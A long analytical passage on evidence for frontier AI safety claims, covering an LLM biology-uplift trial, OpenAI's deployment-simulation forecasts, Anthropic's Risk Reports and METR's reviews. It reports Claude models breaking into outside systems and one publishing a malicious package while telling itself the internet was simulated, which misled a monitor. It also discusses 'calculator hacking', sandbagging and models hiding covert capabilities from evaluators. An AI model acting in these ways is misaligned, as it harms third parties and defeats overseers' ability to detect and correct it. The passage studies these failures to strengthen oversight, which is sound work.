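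In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

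The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the results with what a panel of biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| All three core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
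| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests overestimate how much models help novices, partly because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people can learn what healthy cells look like more easily from a video than from a description.

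The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. If the models made no difference, the chance of this exact split was about 25 percent. If they doubled the odds of success, about two thirds of the people who finished should have come from the group with models, and the chance of the split was about 10 percent. The likelihood ratio for a doubling against no effect is about 0.4, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still think a doubling nearly 30 percent likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

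Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

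The written tests made the models look more helpful to novices than they turned out to be. A claim that a model lacks a capability is safer when the proxy it relies on errs in that direction. But a single trial cannot show that written tests always err that way, and this one covered beginners with four hours of training in using the models. About 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, and current models are far stronger than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

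The trial was also a proxy for a real attack. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did simplified versions of some tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and connect the steps. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

### Forecasts of behaviour after release

Claims about how often a model will misbehave are easier to check, because the developer can release the model and count. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to forecast these rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool, and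 the share of bad replies was the forecast. To check this forecast, the researchers later applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

They compared this simulation with the older test in OpenAI's system cards, which uses prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, while the older test did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured, but it suggests that an improvement on the older test is weak evidence that a model will behave better in use.

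Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, so a forecaster who assumed that the rates would stay the same from one model to the next could also get a high correlation.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than that assumption. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. But developers can't use the 8-of-11 result to decide when to trust the simulation, because they don't know before release which rates will change substantially.

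The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate new replies to its real conversations with users. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the main problem was that the simulated tools and settings did not match the real ones. If they had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

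The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI has therefore shown that the method can produce useful forecasts, but has not yet shown that it would have produced them in time for these release decisions.

Simulation also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar percentage of simulated ones.

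The same graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, so a forecast can be accurate even if the graders are not. If a grader misses half the cases of deception in the simulation and half in real use, the two rates will still agree. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but the developer needs separate evidence that the graders detect misbehaviour. A simulation, like a fixed benchmark, will also usually miss very rare failures.

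Outsiders can run a weaker version of the check. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to catch a developer whose published rates are wrong by a factor of ten.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Developers also need to check their searches through records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

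Anthropic reported in September that this scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff had noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that was to investigate the incidents independently. For the fourth incident, the July scan was an invalid test in the formula's sense. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the incident, because it was not among them.

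Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Either stage could have missed an incident.

Finding the four known incidents again is a kind of positive control, but a small one. If the search detects each serious incident with probability d, independently of the others, it detects all four with probability d⁴. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the lower limit on d:

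d = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

Anthropic can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that its search detects at least about 47 percent of serious incidents.

The search found no new incidents, which also suggests that few remain. Even at a pessimistic detection rate of 47 percent, it would have about an 8 percent chance of missing all of them if there were four more, and a 4 percent chance if there were five. Five or more are therefore unlikely to remain.

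Both calculations assume that the four incidents were independent, but they were not. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner and involved a configuration error that exposed a model to the internet. If any search able to find one would have found them all, they count as a single case, and the lower limit on the detection rate falls to 5 percent. Anthropic also knew about all four before it designed the wider search, so it could look for the signs they had in common.

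A more demanding check would be to hide many kinds of invented incidents among the transcripts and have people who don't know about them run the search. Finding all 59 of 59 invented incidents would support a detection rate of at least 95 percent, although they would raise the same doubt as planted faults in models.

Real incidents avoid that doubt, and Anthropic used three of them to test its monitoring. One of its monitors is a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged about half of the actions in an attack by Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 percent in the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about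 half of the actions. A planted fault would have exposed this weakness only if somebody had thought to include the same claim.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this belief was what the models had written. To test whether it supported the claim, researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. If belief in a simulation explained the attack, these signs should have made the model less willing to continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to about 88 percent, but it continued in about 45 percent of runs with or without the signs.

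A plain statement that the computer Claude was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, so Claude's view of what was real had some influence on what it did. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

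## One developer's argument and its outside reviews

Anthropic has published several versions of its argument about misalignment since October 2025, and METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed some of them. Together, these documents are the fullest public example of a developer explaining why its evidence supports a claim about what its models are disposed to do.

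### From the pilot to the first Risk Report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

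Anthropic's (2025) argument was mainly about Claude Opus 4 and drew on capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. Anthropic wanted the same argument to cover later models of similar ability, so it left out most of what it had learned about Opus 4 after release. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions for coverage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

After each claim in the pilot, Anthropic asked whether deception by the model could make the evidence misleading. This question concerns a support claim. For example, a low score on a sabotage test may be accurate, but it supports the conclusion only if the model was not deceiving its testers.

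In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, explaining that it did not want compliance with its policy to rest on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". This time, Anthropic made the question about deception a separate numbered claim with its own evidence. The claim was that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment, the company's investigation of a model's dispositions before release. This claim does not mention harm, but it lets Anthropic treat a clean assessment as evidence.

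Anthropic made Claim 3 easier to challenge by writing it down, because readers could see that the alignment assessment would lose much of its value if the claim failed. Google DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a limitation of its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its reviewers had to work out for themselves how much of the argument depended on the model not sandbagging. But Claim 3 is a claim that the model is unable to do something, which is an assessment of its capabilities, so Anthropic still had to make the difficult and subjective judgement it wanted to avoid, in a different part of the argument.

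Anthropic kept this structure in its first general Risk Report, also from February. One heading in the report is "Could this picture be distorted by sandbagging?" In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

### Eight claims in August 2026

The August 2026 Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

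Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical or illegal. A model can therefore be misaligned even when everything it writes looks harmless, so Anthropic needs a reason to think it would notice misalignment. It gives that reason in Claim 1: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models.

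The other seven claims are about parts of the total risk, meaning the catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects misaligned computations to cause after its safeguards have done what they can. The company lists eight pathways to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. It then divides the risk into three parts:

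R = R_covered + R_other + R_engineered

The covered part is misalignment that arises on its own in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. The "other" part is harm through an unlisted pathway, and the developer's response to it, Claim 7, is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The engineered part is misalignment that somebody introduced deliberately, and Claim 8 is that this risk is low.

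Anthropic splits the covered risk again, according to whether the misalignment is known and how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

R_i = (probability that it exists) × (expected harm if it exists) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

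| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 rates probability and harm together as low | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

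The middle row is the most fragile because nearly all its reassurance comes from the low probability in Claim 3. Anthropic sets no upper bound on the harm that severe, pervasive misalignment would do, and it says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If the true probability in Claim 3 were one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, this part of the risk would be ten times as large.

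In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the most detailed public criticism of these claims. He accepts the equations as true by definition but does not know how anyone would measure the terms. Anthropic rates the terms in words, as Barrett and colleagues did when they reviewed Google DeepMind's case, so nobody can multiply them.

Mowshowitz also objects to Claim 6, arguing that if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, Anthropic's tests and monitoring would already have missed it, so it is hard to see why its safeguards would stop the harm. The equation requires this reasoning, because its third factor has to be the share of harm that gets through when the misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed. In that case, the safeguards are probably worse than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" makes some allowance for this, but Mowshowitz thinks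 the allowance should be larger.

In Claim 7, Anthropic argues that it has thought hard about the possible pathways and has an answer for each of the eight. Mowshowitz objects that this is like testing a model on examples from its training data. Anthropic worked on these eight pathways because it had thought of them, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle a pathway it had not thought of. The list is still useful because outsiders can use it to look for omissions.

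For some pathways, Claim 5 relies on a chain of four steps. A model that could cause harm would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. The third step depends on the detection rate. If attempts are independent and the monitoring catches half of them, there is a 97 percent chance that it catches at least one in five attempts. If it catches 1 percent, it would take about 300 attempts to reach a 95 percent chance. Anthropic's monitor flagged about half of the actions in one of the cybersecurity incidents and about 1 percent in the most serious. Those rates are for single actions rather than whole attempts, so they can't be used directly in this calculation, but they suggest that a general claim about "the monitoring" covers cases with very different detection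 rates.

### Does the evidence for Claim 1 presuppose it?

Claims 2 to 6 all use the fact that Anthropic has looked for serious misalignment and found none. This counts as evidence only if the models could not have hidden the misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

As Mowshowitz summarises it, the evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly at four things: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving relevant matters out of their written reasoning, disguising what they are doing, and misbehaving selectively. Anthropic measured these abilities in evaluations, but a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately underperform in them.

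An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a severely misaligned model of this generation has a 20 percent chance of having strong covert capabilities. A model without them always does badly on the tests. A model with them does badly only if it underperforms on purpose, and the table gives three guesses at how often that would happen. Suppose also that a misaligned model has a 2 percent chance of a clean record in all of Anthropic's other checks if its covert capabilities are weak, and a 90 percent chance if they are strong. A model that is not misaligned always has a clean record.

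| How often a capable model fails the covert-capability tests on purpose | Chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities, after it does badly | Reduction in the odds of severe misalignment from a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 32-fold |
| 50% | 11% | 8-fold |
| 100% | 20% | 5-fold |

In the last row, the covert-capability tests contribute nothing, and the clean record counts for about a sixth as much as in the first row. Which row applies depends on the model's motives. A model with no hidden aims has little reason to fail on purpose, so the tests measure its abilities well. A severely misaligned model may have a reason to, and Anthropic needs Claim 1 for that kind of model. The evidence is therefore partly circular, because its strength depends on whether the models are trustworthy.

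Anthropic does not claim to have removed this difficulty. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. It also offers four separate arguments for Claim 3, which could in principle support the conclusion even if Claim 1 were doubtful:

- Earlier Anthropic models showed no severe, pervasive misalignment, and the company trained the new ones in similar ways.
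- When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the results were not subtle.
- The particular training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 was somewhat unlikely to produce misalignment that stayed unknown.
- The alignment assessment found none.

Anthropic judges severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two of these arguments, "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. If "unlikely" means a 10 percent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 25 percent, and the doubts about the four arguments are independent, multiplying them gives a chance of one in 1,600. If the doubts overlap completely, the chance stays at 10 percent. The overlap looks considerable, because each argument depends at some point on somebody noticing misalignment, whether in the earlier models, in the deliberately trained ones, during training,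 or in the assessment. If the model were very good at acting covertly, all four arguments would be weaker.

The argument from earlier models is the best reply to the charge of circularity, because if abilities grow in small steps, the first model to hide anything will probably do it clumsily. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale. It says the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2. The size of even the smaller step depends on the measure. On AECI, an index of general capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the score rose from 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 to 62.8 percent for Model 2.

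Even if Claim 1 is true, the inference also requires that somebody checks what the model does. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models wrote openly about what they were doing. They did not need covert capabilities because nobody was checking those transcripts for real intrusions. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz asks, on similar grounds, whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. A failure to check is a more ordinary weakness than a deceptive model and easier to fix, but a low rating on Claim 1 does not protect against it.

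Casar's office also asked for evidence that does not come from transcripts. It was thinking of Mythos 5, which correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes experiments that partly meet this request. It does not cover another incident that occurred while the AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts too, but until it does, Claim 2, which concerns known misalignment, omits a known case.

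### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, according to The Next Web, but it raised the rating to low because of the recent incidents and its own increased uncertainty. The company had become less sure that such arguments are reliable when made by people in its position, though it had not found an error in a particular claim.

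Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk, which averages the risk if an argument is correct and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by how likely each case is, shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in a million if Anthropic's argument is correct and one in a thousand if it is not. Lowering confidence in the argument from 99.9 to 99 percent then raises the overall risk from about two in a million to about 11 in a million, even though the argument's reasoning has not changed.

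Anthropic responded in the same way when it found that its bioweapon classifiers had not covered millions of contractor chats. It judged that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but took it as a sign that there were probably other gaps it did not know about. It also revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The original rating had rested on an unstated support claim that the company had considered every surface where the risk could arise. Anthropic now says it had not considered its human feedback platforms.

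Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that the structure of the argument required it anyway. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and that risk is one part of the total risk. The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" unless Anthropic was using the words loosely.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed about the reasons. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned the possibility of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. People can act on a bias without deciding to, and if a model can do something similar, evidence that it is bad at secret planning is less reassuring. The concern looks more serious after the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic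 now attributes partly to biased reasoning.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and a revised one that it expected Anthropic to publish. It could use its own evidence, because METR (2026) had already measured the length of software tasks that the model could complete and had formed a view of how readily recent Anthropic models cheat. According to an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur, the main disagreements were about the possibility of undetected misbehaviour and the concern that evaluation awareness weakens the alignment assessment. The second disagreement casts doubt on the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment. A model may weaken an assessment without planning to, by behaving better when a situation looks like a test.

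### Sixteen members of staff

In May METR reviewed a different part of the February Risk Report, on the risk that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show differences between models, so, according to METR, it based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

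METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a "no".

The small sample is the easiest of these problems to quantify. If 16 people chosen at random had all answered no, up to 17 percent of the whole staff could still answer yes, at 95 percent confidence. With one answer missing, the limit rises to 18 percent, so the miscount barely affects the statistics, but it suggests that nobody checked the main evidence very carefully.

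A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but not answer the more serious objection, which is that surveys measure what the staff believe, while Anthropic's claim is about what the model can do. Colleagues who use the same tools and talk to one another may share a mistake, whether the survey includes 16 of them or a thousand. Staff surveys still have some value as evidence, because respondents have used the model on real research for weeks, which no benchmark reproduces, and may notice a change in their own work before any test detects it. METR recommended keeping the surveys but improving them with more people, finer answer options and different framing, and adding other sources that would give earlier warning.

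METR also found a gap in the argument that no survey result could have closed. Anthropic had asked about full automation, but AI could speed up research substantially before it replaces anybody, and that speedup could contribute to the same danger.

The evaluators said they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had been limited to the evidence in the report. They accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. That lack of reports is fairly good evidence, because many people outside Anthropic could use the model and had good reason to announce such a result. A single rating would not show that METR judged the safety claim to be probably true but the support claim, that this survey was good evidence for it, to be false.

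Anthropic had meanwhile prepared changes to the report, and METR assessed them in an updated review. METR still advises readers to start with its original review, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Without a review of the original version, a developer could correct a weak argument after release and leave no record of what it had relied on at the time.

### A factor of two

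The August report included an updated early-warning threshold for automated research. A model crosses it when AI doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI assistance. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. But a reader who saw only the August report would have concluded that the models had not yet crossed it.

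The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

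METR was right about the wording, because the measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its companion study of Anthropic in October, METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty in July was similar, and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 48 percent chance that the true figure exceeded 2 and that Anthropic's best guess, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was wrong.

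Experts have also read the threshold differently. After reading the companion study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That is firmer than METR's official verdict of "plausible", though the verdict concerned the models of 15 July and Cotra was writing in November.

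Tests are unlikely to settle such questions soon. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every model gets nearly full marks, a developer has to rely on indirect measures, such as surveys and estimates of acceleration, and more of the argument depends on how people interpret them.

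### What the reviewers saw and what they could publish

METR's access to evidence has varied widely. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials and interviews. For the report on Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that the public version omits and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic says it omits such passages because publishing them could increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gives the omitted text to an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team.

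METR's review of the August misalignment argument had the narrowest basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether the eight claims support the conclusion, but not whether the monitoring works as Anthropic describes or whether the company left out an unfavorable result.

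For the November work on automated research, by contrast, METR saw data on several stages of training, computing power, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. It also interviewed staff. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors develop AI faster.

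That is a serious reason to redact, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the assessment is about. But the redactions leave the public with the conclusion and without most of the argument. METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly which parts of the argument rest on hidden evidence, but they can't judge how strong that evidence is. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. This makes the redacted evidence more important, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

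Greater access seems to have changed METR's views, which would make its review more informative than one that only confirmed what the team already thought. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

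The published reviews are only limited evidence of whether METR is independent. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in at least four of them, but a captured reviewer would have done so anyway, and an independent one would have done so if the ratings were correct. METR's criticisms are better evidence of independence. In May it wrote that the report did not support its own conclusion, which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to write. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, and nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive that.

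The terms have since changed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that the company cannot veto reports by the METR staff who have this access, though it can still require narrow redactions. This answers part of Gyges's criticism, but METR works under an agreement with the company it examines and lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing external reviewers and for their access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz writes that it had not done so for the August report.

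Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the review. Claude raised the concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment, so that a good result would mean less. This criticism is useful whoever makes it, but Claude's agreement with the rest of the assessment would count for much less, because Claude belongs to the same family of models whose honesty is in question.

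### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had two main premises and was simpler and easier to check than Anthropic's argument. But Google DeepMind did not argue for the premise that the model had tried its best. Anthropic does argue for its equivalent premise, Claim 1, though its evidence partly depends on that claim being true.

OpenAI did not need such a premise for GPT-6 Astra, because it treated the model's cyber capability as possibly "Critical" and so did not have to show that the model was unable to do something. This is the safest response to an inconclusive test, but also the most demanding, and it works only where the company has safeguards strong enough for the dangerous case. OpenAI also forecasts how often more common kinds of misbehaviour will occur and compares the forecasts with what happens after release. That tests the support claim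 directly, which nobody can do for a catastrophe.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risk of misalignment from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing a case that each developer had written. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress. A developer's case directs attention to the risks and evidence that the developer has chosen, and METR's May review shows how much that choice can matter. But an outside team knows less about the company's systems and may not know what to ask for.

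### Expert judgement without agreed methods

In September 2026 Cotra argued that there are no settled methods yet to audit a developer against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the profession agreed on beforehand, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same result. There are no comparable rules for how many failed tests justify the claim that a model lacks covert capabilities, or for how large a staff survey has to be. Regulators writing such rules now would probably base them on existing tests. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work stopped distinguishing between models within a few months, and a company could have kept passing an audit based on them while the risk increased.

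The main argument for relying on expert judgement is that experts with good access can notice that a measure has stopped working, weigh evidence that nobody anticipated, and say that a conclusion is right even though the argument for it is poor. METR did all three in May, whereas Anthropic would have passed a checklist item on whether it had surveyed its staff.

Judgement is harder to check than a rule, especially when readers can't see the evidence behind it. The public cannot tell whether METR weighed the redacted evidence well, and METR has seldom had to make a judgement that events could later prove wrong. Some improvements would not require publishing secrets. Brinsa reports that METR described what most of the staff who worked on the November assessment believed, which tells readers more than a single verdict because it shows that some staff may have disagreed. Evaluators could also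 record forecasts, for instance of how much AI is speeding up research, before they see the private data, and then publish how far the data changed their minds. A second team could read the same redacted evidence without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams often disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence does not determine the answer, even without seeing it.

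## Whether the checks need checks without end

If two teams of reviewers read the same hidden evidence and reach the same verdict, both may still have made the same mistake. A sceptic can raise the same doubt about a third team, and about every other check in a safety argument, because a check is also evidence, and somebody has to judge what it supports.

The general pattern is that evidence E supports a safety claim C only if a support claim S₁ is true. S₁ needs evidence of its own, E₁, which supports it only if a further support claim S₂ is true, and so on. For the developer with the 520 harmful requests, the safety claim is that the model will not help a poisoner, and the chain might begin like this:

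- E: the scorer marked none of the 520 answers harmful.
- S₁: the test would have exposed a model that helps poisoners.
- E₁: the test did expose a model that the developer had trained to help poisoners.
- S₂: the test would expose a model that had become unsafe in some other way just as easily.
- E₂: the test also exposed models that the developer had made unsafe by four other methods.
- S₃: these methods cover the ways in which a new model is likely to be unsafe.

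If the developer must justify every item before relying on the one above it, it can never rely on C.

### Three possible shapes

Philosophers have known since antiquity that such a chain must go on forever, return to a claim it has already used, or stop at a claim that nothing supports. They call this the Münchhausen trilemma. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) proves a version of it as a theorem about diagrams in which each claim is a point, with an arrow to every claim it helps to justify. Any such diagram must contain a point with no incoming arrow, a loop, or an infinite path. This is because a walk backwards along the arrows from any point cannot end if it never reaches an unsupported claim and never revisits an old one.

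The proof doesn't depend on what "justify" means, so it applies to any safety case. But it shows only which shapes are possible, and philosophers have defended all three as acceptable. A written safety case is finite, so it must contain unsupported claims or loops, and published cases include examples of both. Goemans and colleagues assumed without evidence that there were only two important ways for evaluators to miss a model's full ability. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack strong covert capabilities depends partly on the models not having hidden those capabilities.

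### Carroll's tortoise

Even logic seems to produce a regress. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll has the Tortoise accept two premises from a proof in geometry:

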